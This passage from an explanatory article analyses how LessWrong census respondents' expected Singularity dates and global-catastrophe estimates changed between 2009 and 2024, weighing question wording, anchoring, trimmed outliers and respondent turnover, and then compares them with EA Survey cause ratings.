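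After the 2012 census, a reader suggested that the forum's discussions of existential risk might be "somewhat misallocated". Almost a third of respondents had chosen one of the two kinds of pandemic, more than twice the share of any other disaster, and another reader remarked that the forum didn't focus much on pandemics. This challenge is stronger than the one about the institute because it doesn't depend on AI's exact rank. But the votes alone aren't enough to conclude that the forum had its priorities wrong. The right priorities also depend on how much each person could contribute, and a forum full of programmers might have had more to offer on AI than on disease. They also depend on whether the survivors could recover, which the question leaves out.

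### After 2016

The 2016 census is the last one with published answers to this question. Namespace published no results for 2017, so it is unclear whether that year's form still included it. The question was gone by 2022, when the traditional census questions in Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* covered the Singularity and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) but not the type of catastrophe. The 2023 and 2024 results don't include it either.

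The remaining questions provide only indirect evidence about AI. The estimated probability of catastrophe was higher in 2023 and 2024 than in any of the five years in the table, but the surveys didn't ask respondents what they expected to cause it. Covid-19, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT all happened between 2016 and 2023, and any of them could have raised the estimate.

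By 2022, three quarters of respondents who named a year for the Singularity expected it by 2060, so few of them could still have chosen another catastrophe because they thought advanced AI would arrive after 2100. A much larger share of respondents than in earlier surveys also worked in or studied AI. Both changes make it likely that AI would be the top answer if the question were asked again, probably by a clear margin.

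That is an inference, and an early date for the Singularity is weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because some respondents hope for it. Someone who expects it in 2040 and thinks it will go well could still choose a pandemic as the most likely catastrophe.

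## When did they expect the Singularity, or AI that matches human experts?

In 2013 and 2014 the median respondent who named a year expected the Singularity around 2090. The median was 2043 in early 2023 and 2040 in the two censuses published since then. The big shift to earlier dates came in the years after 2016, when nobody published a full census, so it is hard to date.

### The dates, census by census

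The table's last column gives the horizon, which is the median year minus the year in which people answered. Where the organisers published trimmed medians and quartiles, the table uses those, but the counts generally include the answers they cut. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Census | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Answers | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 2067 | – | – | 58 |
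| 2011 | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | – | 69 |
| 2012 | – | – | 2150 | – | – |
| 2013 | 2060 | 2089 | 2150 | 1,195 | 76 |
| 2014 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 1,177 | 76 |
| 2016 | After 2042 | After 2060 | 2150 | – | More than 44 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2043 | 2060 | 135 | 20 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 397 | 17 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 201 | 16 |

The horizon for the 2022 survey is counted from 2023. In *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey*, the request for comments on the draft form, Screwtape was comfortable counting answers from late January and early February as part of the previous year. The table has no row for the 2025 census, which is unpublished.

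Alexander left the 2012 answers out of that year's results post, so they exist only in the public spreadsheet. A reader who went through them had to filter out entries such as 30, 1800 and 2147483647. Screwtape, who compared the censuses when writing up 2023, was puzzled that the upper quartile had stayed at exactly 2150 for five censuses in a row, almost certainly 2011 to 2014 and 2016. The 2012 median was probably between 2080 and 2090, like the medians in the surveys before and after it.

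The limits for 2016 come from the same comparison. Screwtape noticed that the 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 lower quartile, and the 2022 upper quartile was earlier than the 2016 median.

In 2014, three quarters of the answers were 2060 or later, but in 2023 three quarters were 2060 or earlier.

The middle half of the answers covered 90 years in 2014 and only 28 in 2024, mostly because the expected dates moved closer. In proportion to how long they expected to wait, respondents disagreed at least as much as before. In 2014 the lower quartile was 46 years away and the upper quartile 136, about three times as far. In 2024 they were 8 and 36 years away, so the upper quartile was four and a half times as far.

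Respondents' preference for round numbers, which kept the median survival estimate at 80%, probably also explains why the upper quartile stayed at 2150 for so long and has stayed at 2060 since 2022.

Alexander remarked in 2011 that the Singularity had "gotten later" since 2009, and the median kept rising until 2014. The rise from 2009 to 2011 is doubtful because at most about 130 people gave a year in 2009. If their answers were as spread out as those in 2011, chance alone could have put the 2009 median anywhere from the late 2050s to about 2090. The later censuses are large enough to show that the median was at least not getting earlier between 2011 and 2014. The typical estimate moved later by a year or more each year.

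A reader of the 2011 results compared the dates with the Maes–Garreau law, a half-serious claim that people predict the technology they hope for will arrive just before they die. The 2011 dates were too late to fit the law. The median respondent was 25 and could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date for the Singularity. In 2024 the predicted date was too early to fit, since the median respondent was 31 and would be only 47 in 2040.

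### Which year were people supposed to give?

In 2011 Alexander asked respondents for a year with "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after that year". He told anyone who thought it would never happen to leave the box blank. Respondents started arguing about the instruction while the census was still open, because someone unsure whether there would be a Singularity could reasonably read it in two ways.

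On the conditional reading, respondents assume that the Singularity will happen and give their median date. On the running-total reading, they give the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have happened, and the chance that it never happens counts toward the remaining 50%.

Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 60% chance of ever happening, spread over time like this:

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened | Share of the 60% |
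|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 12% | 20% |
| 2070 | 30% | 50% |
| 2100 | 42% | 70% |
| 2140 | 50% | 83% |
| Ever | 60% | 100% |

The two readings give answers 70 years apart for the same beliefs. On the conditional reading, this person writes 2070, the median of their dates given that it happens. On the running-total reading, they write 2140, the date by which their total probability reaches 50%. They think there is a 60% chance that it ever happens, and 50 is 83% of 60, so 2140 is the 83rd percentile of the same dates.

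The gap grows with a person's doubt that a Singularity will happen. If they give it a 95% chance, the running total reaches 50% at the 53rd percentile, close to the median. At 80%, it does so at the 63rd percentile. If the chance is below 50%, the total never gets that high, so the running-total reading has no answer. One respondent thought the Singularity slightly less than 50% likely. Leaving the answer blank would have implied a firm belief that it would never happen, a much stronger view than this person held.

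Another reader worked out a more extreme case, in which someone sees a 26% chance of a Singularity in the next thousand years and each later millennium is half as likely as the one before. The chances add up to 52%. Half of that falls before the year 3011, so 3011 is the conditional answer, but the running total doesn't reach 50% until nearly 7000.

A respondent in 2011 pointed out that one person who thought the Singularity 50.01% likely, and who used the running total, could ruin the mean by giving a very late date. A date thousands of years off may therefore be an honest answer to the question as that person read it, although an organiser can't distinguish it from a joke in the spreadsheet.

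The instruction about blanks also led some people to answer without much thought. One respondent had skipped other questions they felt unqualified to answer and would have skipped this one too, but gave a year because a blank meant "never".

The next census, in 2012, settled the argument. According to a reader who later compared the forms, respondents were explicitly asked to assume a Singularity occurs and to give a year that it was equally likely to fall before or after. Screwtape found the question's wording nearly the same from year to year, except for the advice on when to leave it blank.

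The 2009 and 2011 medians may therefore be somewhat too late compared with the rest of the series. If many people had used the running total in 2011 and the new wording stopped them, the median should have become earlier, but it moved from 2080 in 2011 to 2089 in 2013. Either few people had used the running total, or expectations moved later by more than nine years. Neither possibility much affects the later fall to 2040, because the 2013 and 2014 answers came after the clarification.

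### Did the year 2100 influence the answers?

The catastrophe question mentions 2100, and in 2011 it originally came before the Singularity question. This order probably caused anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant.

Two respondents reported that anchoring affected them. One had read a warning about it in the thread and tried to think of other years, including 1776, but still entered 2100. The other gave a much nearer year than their earlier comments suggested.

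Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and compared the answers given before and after the change. In *2011 Survey Results* he reported that a t-test, which checks whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce, found no significant difference. The observed difference was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would predict.

The t-test is only weak evidence against anchoring, because it compares means. Alexander considered the mean answer to this question useless because some people had entered enormous numbers. Unless he removed those before the test, they would have hidden a difference of ten or twenty years. Anchoring also needn't move the mean much, since it would pull a guess of 2060 later and a guess of 2200 earlier. Its clearest sign would be answers bunched more tightly around 2100, so comparing the two groups' quartiles would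 have been a better check.

The later results are more convincing. The write-ups for 2022, 2023 and 2024 again put the catastrophe question before the Singularity question. If the survey forms used the same order, respondents had just read "2100", and the typical respondent still gave a year around 2040. Anchoring may have influenced some answers in 2011, but it can't have kept the median near the end of the century by itself.

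### What the organisers threw out

The means for 2013, 2023 and 2024 depend on which answers the organisers deleted, just as the 2022 mean did.

| Census and rule | Answers kept | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, everything | 1,195 | 167 billion | 2090 |
| 2013, without past years or years of more than four digits | – | 2150 | 2089 |
| 2023, everything | 397 | 2051 | 2040 |
| 2023, without past years | 391 | 2071 | 2040 |
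| 2023, without past years or anything from 2500 on | 383 | 2059 | 2040 |
| 2024, everything | 201 | 2677 | 2040 |
| 2024, without past years or anything after 3000 | 193 | 2062 | 2040 |

In 2013 the organisers complained that some people had filled the whole answer field with 9s. The published mean and standard deviation are almost exactly what two such answers would produce, each giving a year of about 100 trillion. A year later the organisers wrote that the mean depended almost entirely on which "stupid responses" they chose to delete, while the median practically never changed.

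In 2023 the untrimmed mean looked plausible only because errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The six answers that gave past years averaged roughly 715, so some of them must have been very small numbers. A few may have been sincere, since someone who writes 30 could easily mean thirty years from now. Removing these six raised the mean by 20 years. Screwtape then removed eight answers of 2500 or later, which lowered it by 13 years, and warned readers that the cut-off was "super arbitrary".

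In 2024 Screwtape used a different rule, dropping years after 3000 but keeping a cluster of answers at 2500 that the 2023 rule would have removed. Whether the mean rose or fell between the two surveys depends on the organiser's choice of cut-off. The final means in the write-ups rose by almost four years, from 2058.6 to 2062.4. But the eight late answers that Screwtape cut in 2023 averaged about 2680, and the 2024 rule would have kept most or all of them. Under that rule the 2023 mean would be close to 2071, and the mean would have fallen by about nine years. Only the medians and quartiles are therefore worth comparing across years.

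### What if the people who left it blank are counted?

The medians cover only people who gave a year, so they could have fallen without anybody changing their mind if sceptics had stopped taking the census or started leaving the question blank. The number of answers is a partial check on whether more people left it blank.

In 2013, 73% of respondents gave a year for the Singularity, and in 2014, 78% did. In the three censuses since 2022, the share was between 71% and 73%. Some people who didn't answer had given up on the long form, so a comparison with the catastrophe question is also useful. In each of the five censuses, 15% to 20% fewer people dated the Singularity than estimated the chance of catastrophe, so the proportion who gave an estimate but no date has stayed about the same.

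Even if everyone who left the question blank believed that the Singularity would never happen, the median for all 279 respondents in 2024 would be no later than 2060. That median would be the 140th earliest answer, which comes before the upper quartile (2060) of the 201 people who gave a year. The same calculation gives the same limit for 2022 and 2023. For 2013 and 2014, it would move the medians from about 2090 to somewhere between 2090 and 2150.

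The median fell by about 30 years even if blank answers count as "never" in the recent censuses and are left out of the older ones, the comparison that makes the fall smallest. Blank answers therefore can't explain the fall, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same kind of people took each census.

### When did expectations move?

The chart of Singularity dates surprised Screwtape, who suspected a calculation error but found the same numbers in several of the older results posts.

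The median fell by at least 17 years between the 2016 census and February 2023, and by nearly 50 if the 2016 figure was close to the 2014 one. The small censuses of 2017 and 2020 don't help narrow down when it fell. *2022 LessWrong Census?* (2022), a forum post proposing a revival, blamed the lapse mainly on a lack of will and time. It called for more focus on alignment research and on AI timelines, meaning people's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. That suggests interest in the subject had grown before Screwtape's first census, though one person's proposal doesn't show which dates people expected.

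The 2022 census closed at the end of February 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't have caused the drop. In the next census, in December 2023, nine months after the release, the median was only three years earlier, at 2040 instead of 2043. With 132 answers in the earlier census, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The median was still 2040 in 2024.

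So most of the shift toward earlier dates had happened by February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The census figures fit a sudden drop after that release as well as they fit a gradual decline over six years. Estimates changed only slightly after GPT-4, which counts a little against a sudden drop. If ChatGPT had taken decades off the typical estimate, a clearly better model a few months later might have taken off a few more years. But ChatGPT may have surprised people, and GPT-4 may only have confirmed what they already believed.

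Screwtape's explanation was the pace of recent progress. Someone looking back five years from 2016 would have seen limited investment and few dramatic public advances. In 2023, the previous five years felt like "a wild ride", and people may have begun to see the Singularity as a problem for their own lifetimes rather than their grandchildren's.

Machine learning researchers saw the same progress but moved their dates much less. Their aggregate date for machines that outperform human workers at every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022).

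The 2022 census was also small, and the people who answer a little-advertised survey tend to be a forum's keenest members. In 2011 a reader's analysis of 822 respondents found that people with strong ties to the community expected the Singularity sooner and were more likely to give a date. Having more of them in the 2022 sample could have exaggerated that year's fall in the median date. But the 2023 census had three times as many respondents and a slightly earlier median, so a small turnout can't be the main reason for the fall.

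### When will AI do the work of experts?

The question Screwtape added in 2023 asks for the year when AI can do the "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do", a lower bar than the Singularity. The 425 answers had a median of 2030 and quartiles of 2026 and 2035. The median was seven years after the survey, compared with 17 years for the Singularity.

The wording leaves open whether AI has to manage all such tasks or only some of them, how reliably, and at what cost. People who thought GPT models already met the description could answer with the current year or an earlier one. Of the 425 people, 31 gave 2023 or earlier, and Screwtape conceded that those who said it had already happened "have a point about the wording". Removing their answers moved the lower quartile from 2026 to 2027 but did not change the median or upper quartile.

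Unlike most definitions of AGI, the question uses the word "currently" to fix the standard at what experts did in 2023, so it stays the same even if experts later take on harder work with AI's help. The question also leaves out physical work, which many people expect machines to master later than desk work.

The gap between the two medians is ten years. It is tempting to read this as the time that respondents expected to pass between expert-level AI and the Singularity, which would be a long delay for a community that had mostly favoured Yudkowsky's rapid version of the Singularity in 2009. But the difference between two medians isn't the same as the typical person's gap. The published quartiles are compatible with quite different groups. Here are two imaginary sets of three people, each with a median of 2030 for expert tasks and 2040 for the Singularity:

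| Person | First set: expert tasks, then Singularity | Gap | Second set: expert tasks, then Singularity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026, 2033 | 7 years | 2026, 2040 | 14 years |
| B | 2030, 2040 | 10 years | 2030, 2033 | 3 years |
| C | 2035, 2060 | 25 years | 2035, 2060 | 25 years |

The typical gap is 10 years in the first set and 14 in the second. About 28 more people gave a date for expert-level AI than for the Singularity, presumably including some who expected very capable machines but no Singularity. Their answers affect only the median for expert-level AI.

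If the people who expected expert-level AI soonest also expected the Singularity soonest, as seems likely, the first set is closer to the truth. The quartiles then suggest that people who expected expert-level AI early expected the Singularity about seven years later, while those who expected expert-level AI late allowed about 25 years. People who believe progress is slow would expect both a later date for expert-level AI and a longer gap before the Singularity. Reading the expert question loosely, as a test that AI could pass by doing a few tasks well, would also lengthen the apparent gap. Subtracting one date from the other for each respondent in the raw data would show how common long gaps were, but Screwtape's results post only summarizes the two dates separately.

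The two sets of answers also overlap. A quarter of respondents who gave a date for the Singularity expected it by 2033, while a quarter of those who gave a date for expert-level AI did not expect even that until 2035 or later.

The 2024 results don't include the question about expert-level AI, and the 2022 results had nothing like it. The median date for the Singularity stayed at 2040 between December 2023 and December 2024, but we can't tell whether the expected date for expert-level AI changed over that time because there is only one result for it.

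## Did respondents change their minds, or did the respondents change?

Most respondents to the recent censuses had no earlier answer to revise. Roughly a quarter of the 2024 respondents had been in the community long enough to have taken the 2014 census, and fewer than that probably did. So individuals updating their own forecasts can't be the main reason the median Singularity date fell. The growing share of respondents who work in AI doesn't explain it either, because that alone would have moved the median by a few years, and it fell by 40 years between 2011 and 2024.

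### How a median moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose three people take a census and predict the Singularity in 2050, 2080 and 2150, so the median is 2080. Before the next census, the person who said 2080 reads about a new AI system and switches to 2040. The median falls to 2050. Suppose instead that nobody switches, but the person who said 2150 loses interest in the forum and a newcomer who says 2040 takes their place. The median again falls to 2050.

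Newcomers can give earlier dates for two reasons. The census may reach a different kind of person, because the organiser advertises it in different places or the forum's topics have changed. The median then moves even though nobody has changed their mind. Or the same kind of person may join, but form their first opinion in 2021 instead of 2011, after ten more years of AI progress. In that case, opinion among people of that kind has changed, even if no member has revised their estimate.

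### How many people come back

The table shows how much the group has changed. The last column covers people who work in AI or study it. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Census | Had taken an earlier census | Median time in the community | Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | – | 23% | 3.9% |
| 2012 | 38.7% | 2 years | 26% | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 24.7% | 5 years | 40% | 18.0% |
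| 2023 | 30.7% | 5 years | 38% | 15.6% |
| 2024 | 51.7% | 5 years | 41% | 15.4% |

Turnover was high from the start. In 2012, over half of those who said whether they had taken the 2011 census had not. Alexander estimated that his roughly 1,200 respondents included 500 who had taken it, 400 who had been around in 2011 but skipped it, and 300 new people. If that is right, more than half of the 1,090 people who answered in 2011 did not take the 2012 census. Active members were more likely to have taken both. About 75% of those who had written posts for the forum's main section had taken the previous census, while about 75% of those who only read the forum had not.

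The 2022 figure matters most for the Singularity date, because the big fall in estimates came between the 2016 and 2022 censuses. According to *2022 Survey Results*, only 45 respondents had taken any earlier census, so almost nobody could have answered in both 2016 and 2022.

The 51.7% share of returning respondents in 2024 mostly reflects a shortage of newcomers, not a return to stability. Returning respondents fell from 166 to 140, while first-timers fell from 349 to 119. Some returning respondents may have taken only the census a year before, so time in the community is a better guide to who might have answered in the early years. In 2024, 22% of respondents had been in the community for more than ten years, and some others gave exactly ten.

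Respondents' ages also suggest that the respondents changed. If the same people had kept answering, their average age would have risen by a year every year. Alexander joked in *2011 Survey Results* that the average member had aged about one week since spring 2009. The mean stayed at about 27 until 2014 and was 28 in 2016. Screwtape compared this to a college campus, where students leave and others of the same age replace them. The mean has since risen to 32 in 2024, or by about half a year per year.

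High turnover doesn't have to move a median, though. The sample grew more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011, and most of the probability estimates changed by only a point or two. Alexander took this as a sign that the census was "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion". The median catastrophe probability then stayed at 20% through 2016 despite the turnover. Newcomers in those years evidently had much the same views on catastrophe as the people they replaced.

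### What the most committed members believed in 2011

The best evidence that forecasts depend on who answers is the reader's analysis of 822 respondents to the 2011 census. The reader put karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community on a common scale, averaged them into one score, and checked whether that score was related to each of the other answers.

People with higher scores expected the Singularity sooner, thought a global catastrophe was more likely, and named unfriendly AI more often. They were no older or younger than the others, so age doesn't explain the differences.

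All these differences had p < .01, so if commitment had no connection with the answers, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries. The reader ran about 25 such comparisons. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.25 false findings in that many, so it is unlikely to account for all three results.

The reader also checked whether the pattern came from longtime members who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias. A score based only on karma and reading gave the same results for every question except politics, where the link depended on how long people had been in the community.

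The reader reported the direction and statistical significance of the differences but not their size, and with 822 people a small difference can be significant. The Singularity result was significant only after the reader cut down the extreme dates. For questions with several categories, including the one on the most likely catastrophe, the reader tested whether there was any effect overall and then judged by eye where it lay. A single census also can't show whether reading the forum makes people more worried about AI, so that their dates move sooner as they stay, or whether worried people read more and stay longer without changing their minds.

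Regular meetup attendance, another sign of commitment, provides a weaker check from recent years. Screwtape listed what correlated with it in 2022. The correlation with the catastrophe question was 0.001 across 160 people, but a sample of that size would miss any correlation much below 0.15, and some of those people may have answered the question backwards. The correlation with the Singularity date was −0.068, in the same direction as in 2011, but Screwtape seems to have calculated it with the absurd dates still included, so it means very little.

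These results matter for the trends because recent respondents are more committed by at least one measure. About 40% have read all or nearly all of the Sequences, compared with about a quarter in 2011 and 2012. Screwtape, who deliberately didn't advertise the 2022 census, suspected that the share jumped after 2016 because fewer people found the census and those who did were disproportionately the keenest readers. If more committed respondents still give sooner dates and higher risk estimates, this change in the sample exaggerated both trends.

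### How far could more AI workers move the date?

An invented example shows how much the growing share of AI workers could matter. Suppose people inside and outside AI hold the views below and never change them. Each percentage is the share of a group that expects the Singularity by the given year. The figures for people outside AI match the real 2011 quartile and median, 2050 and 2080, and everything else is made up.

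| Invented group | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside AI | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| People in AI | 40% | 50% | 75% |

If 4% of respondents work in AI, 26% of the whole group expect the Singularity by 2050 and 51% by 2080. If the answers in between are spread evenly, the median is about 2079. If 15% work in AI, the shares are 28.75% and 53.75%, and the median is between 2075 and 2076. Nearly quadrupling the share of AI workers moves the median a little over three years earlier.

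Even if every respondent who works in AI expected the Singularity by 2040, the median would move only from about 2077 to about 2069, a fifth of the actual shift. For the median to reach 2040 on this assumption, 37.5% of respondents would have to work in AI. On the milder assumption in the table, the median would not reach 2040 even if every respondent worked in AI, because only 40% of the AI group expects the Singularity by then.

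It isn't certain that people who work in AI make the median date earlier. The machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave later dates than the census respondents did, though for a different milestone. AI workers who read LessWrong may well expect earlier dates than their colleagues, but no organiser has published their answers separately. The share of respondents who work in AI also can't explain what has happened since 2022, because it has fallen slightly from 18.0% and the median date hasn't become later.

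Other changes in the sample could add to this one. In 2011, at most a quarter of the dates were 2040 or sooner. In 2024, half were. If the forum's readers still held the views of 2011, those who expected a date of 2040 or sooner would have had to become at least three times as likely to answer, relative to everyone else. That is possible, because the number of respondents fell by three quarters, and most of those lost could have been sceptics. But more than half of the 2024 respondents had joined within the previous five years, so they were not left over from an older, more sceptical group. The simplest explanation is that they arrived with earlier dates than their predecessors had.

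It is much harder to tell how many long-standing members also revised their dates. In 2024, a quarter of the dates were 2060 or later, and about a quarter of respondents had been around for ten years or more. The published figures are therefore consistent with every one of these veterans having kept a late date. That would be a strange coincidence, especially since the most committed members gave earlier dates than others in 2011, but only an analysis of individual answers could rule it out.

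### How much of the rise in catastrophe estimates could come from the sample?

The arithmetic is simpler for the catastrophe probability because the organisers published means, and a group's mean is the average of its subgroups' means, weighted by size. The mean rose by 9.8 points between 2012 and 2024, while the share of respondents in AI rose by 12.1 points. If the larger share of people in AI explained the whole rise, their estimates would have to average 81 points higher than everyone else's. Everyone else would then average about 26% and people in AI about 107%, which is impossible.

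An increase in committed readers can't explain the whole rise either. The share who had read nearly all of the Sequences grew by about 15 points, so their estimates would have to be about 64 points higher than everyone else's to explain it. That gap alone would have produced more spread than the 2012 answers had.

Together, these two changes in the sample could explain a fair part of the rise in catastrophe estimates. If people in AI and committed readers each gave estimates 10 points higher than other respondents, and the two effects simply added up, the mean would have risen by about 2.7 points even if nobody had changed their mind. With gaps of 20 points it would have risen by about 5.5, more than half of the total, but gaps that large are probably unrealistic. For the Sequences readers of 2012, a 20-point gap would mean a correlation of about 0.34 between reading and fear of catastrophe,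 twice as strong as the correlation *2014 Survey Results* found between those fears and support for MIRI's mission. The change in the sample therefore explains more of the rise in catastrophe estimates than of the fall in the Singularity date, though probably less than half of the rise.

### Following the same people

Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones would settle the question most directly. A reader of an early census suggested that respondents put their names through a hash function, which turns text into a code that is very hard to reverse, and enter the same code every year. Another thought that matching people on stable facts in their answers would work almost as well, despite occasional false matches.

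Screwtape inherited the form's ID key from an earlier organiser and uses it to see whether people become more rational with time in the community. With enough matches, the key would also show how much of any change in the forecasts came from returning respondents revising their answers, from people leaving, and from people joining. If the returning respondents of 2024 had moved their own dates forward since their first census, that would be the first direct evidence in the series that individuals changed their minds.

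Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same people's answers over time for the Singularity or the catastrophe question. The sample would be small. At most 140 people in 2024 could be matched with an earlier answer, and about 100 of them would have a date to compare if they named a year as often as other respondents. Most of those pairs may go back only a year or two, after the big fall. The 45 returning respondents of 2022 would be more useful, if the older files have keys that match theirs. The public data would provide fewer matches, because about a third of the 2022 respondents asked to be left out of it. People who take the same long survey twice are also not typical readers, so their changes of mind might not represent those of other readers.

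A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers included some people who had also answered in 2016. A member of the survey team explained under AI Impacts' 2022 results that these people got exactly the same question again, even though the team had reworded it for others. Any change in their answers therefore couldn't be due to new wording.

A rougher test is possible without keys to match individual respondents across surveys. The 2024 respondents with ten or more years in the community belong to the generation that answered in 2014, when the median date was 2090. If their median is now close to 2040, many of that generation must have changed their minds, unless those who expected a late Singularity were much more likely to leave. The recent censuses include a question about time in the community, so anyone with the spreadsheet could run this comparison.

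The mix of respondents may be about to change again. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape proposed covering much more of the rationalist community and asked its branches, including forecasters and people in AI alignment, to contribute questions. The call for responses, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), also encouraged people who don't consider themselves rationalists to respond, because they would make a good control group. If many of them answered, a change in the 2025 median would be hard to interpret without separating newcomers from repeat respondents.

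## How do effective altruists and people who work on AI risk answer?

People who work on catastrophic risk give probabilities close to those in the latest census. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders in the field was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, while the 2024 census median was a 30% chance of a global catastrophe. Effective altruists are harder to compare with either group, because the organisers of the EA Survey ask how many resources each cause deserves. Their published results on causes, from 2014 to 2024, include no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI.

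### What the EA Survey asks

The EA Survey has had eight editions, in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. As of February 2026, the 2024 edition was the newest one covered in *Effective Altruism Survey*, a running list of posts about the survey.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked respondents to say yes or no to each cause on a list. Of 813 effective altruists, 332 supported work on AI risk, 301 supported work on other existential risks, and 579 supported fighting poverty. Some people supported work on both AI risk and other existential risks. Since 2015 respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from one that should get no resources to one that should be the top priority.

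In 2019 respondents also had to choose a single broad area, and 41% chose the long-term future, which included catastrophic and existential risks. In a supplement in the winter of 2023–24, about 600 people said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 23% to AI risk and 16% to other existential risks.

The organisers have asked about probabilities on one other subject, whether ants have experiences such as pain. Since 2022 they have asked respondents whether they agree that this is more than 10% likely, or more than 50% likely. In 2022, 56% agreed with the 10% statement. The same format would work for an AI catastrophe, but none of the published statements is about one.

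### How the ratings moved

The table gives the share of respondents who called each cause the top or a near-top priority. Where the organisers published only a range covering several causes, it gives that range.

| Edition | People rating causes | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 1,470 | About 45% | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2018 | Up to 2,455 | 31–48% | 31–48% | 22% |
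| 2019 | At least 1,687 | 44–49% | 44–49% | 22–29% |
| 2024 | 1,795–1,877 | About 70% | 62% | – |

The 2017 row comes from McCormick's *EA Survey 2017 Series: Cause Area Preferences* (2017), which gives 62.7% for the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% for everywhere else. The next two rows come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* and *EA Survey 2019*. The last row comes from Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* (2025) and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which summarizes the same results.

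AI risk has gained the most support. In the 2017 edition, 237 people (about 16%) called it the top priority, and 35% did in 2024. According to McCormick, the share who wanted no resources for AI fell from about 16% to about 6% by 2017. Hurford and Barnett concluded from the early editions that effective altruists were becoming more favourable to AI as a cause. By 2022, when about 3,000 people answered, AI risk and global poverty had the highest average ratings, and in 2024 they tied for first place.

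Biosecurity has broad support, but few respondents consider it the top priority. Only 4% did in 2018 and 2019, and only 6% in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2024, 15% did, and another 47% rated it just below the top. Its average rating has slipped since 2022.

Nuclear security has always had low ratings, and it is unclear when they peaked. Pedersen and Moss put the peak for most causes in 2020 and suggest the war in Ukraine as one reason. But the 2020 survey opened that November, fifteen months before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ratings for nuclear security and biosecurity both jumped between the 2020 and 2022 surveys. A 2022 peak fits the war better, and the nuclear security rating has fallen since.

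Unlike the census, the EA Survey has asked people whether they changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they started with. More than half of those had moved away from global poverty, and more than half towards the long-term future. Rethink Priorities found more switching among people who called themselves highly engaged. These answers rely on memory, and they leave out people who disliked the movement's turn towards AI and quit. In the same survey, differences over causes were the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in effective altruism. Changes of mind and departures probably both raised AI's rating.

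### Effective altruists from LessWrong

LessWrong was once the main route into effective altruism. In 2014, 255 of the 813 respondents, or 31%, had first heard of the movement there, and in 2015 the figure was 20%. Hurford and colleagues warned that they might have oversampled LessWrong readers, since they had advertised the survey there but not on the websites of several large effective altruist organisations. They also cite a count of 468 effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong census, more than a quarter of its respondents, so the two surveys partly record the same people's views.

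The published comparisons of cause ratings cover LessWrong members, whether or not they first heard of effective altruism there. In 2014 these members were more likely than others to support work on existential risk, and in 2018 they gave AI substantially more support than others did.

From the 2019 results, Rethink Priorities estimated that the odds of rating AI the top priority were 2.5 times greater for a LessWrong member than for an otherwise similar non-member, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 3.4. For example, if 20% of non-members rated AI the top priority, about 38% of similar members would. When respondents had to pick one broad area, members were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future.

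The analysts thought their models probably overstated such differences. The models for individual causes explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings, so membership is a weak predictor of any one person's views. The reports on later editions mainly compare more and less engaged effective altruists, and the more engaged group rates AI higher.

### Why a rating is not a probability

Someone deciding how much money a cause should get has to consider how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be, how much extra money would help and how much others already spend. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe and that more funding could cut that risk by a tenth, or 0.4 percentage points. Ben thinks the chance is 40% but that more funding could cut it by only one two-hundredth, or 0.2 points. Anna has more reason than Ben to call AI the top priority, even though she thinks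 a catastrophe is ten times less likely.

The scale also doesn't specify how many people an AI disaster would have to kill, or by when. Respondents compare AI with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, where the harm is already happening, so its probability isn't in question. They also apply the labels in their own ways. In 2018, 403 people chose several top priorities, though they were told to choose one.

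The EA Survey and the census can rank dangers differently without disagreeing about the facts. In the 2016 census, more people chose nuclear war than AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. Two years later, effective altruists rated AI well above nuclear security. A person could hold both views by thinking nuclear war the more likely cause of catastrophe but AI the more neglected problem, since governments have worked on nuclear weapons for decades. For the same reason, the fall in nuclear security's rating after 2022 doesn't show that effective altruists came to think nuclear war less likely.

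### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

The write-ups of Alexander's reader surveys contain no figures on AI risk or timelines. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) gives the number of respondents (5,981) and links to the questions, automatic summaries and data, but doesn't discuss any answers. In 2025 Alexander highlighted results on politics, long Covid, architecture, crime, cryptocurrency and the drug ayahuasca.

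About 5,500 people each year let Alexander publish their answers, so anyone could check the form for questions on AI and compute the results from the spreadsheet. Without those calculations, these surveys provide no figure to compare with the census. The 2025 results seem to be the latest.

### The Oxford conference of 2008

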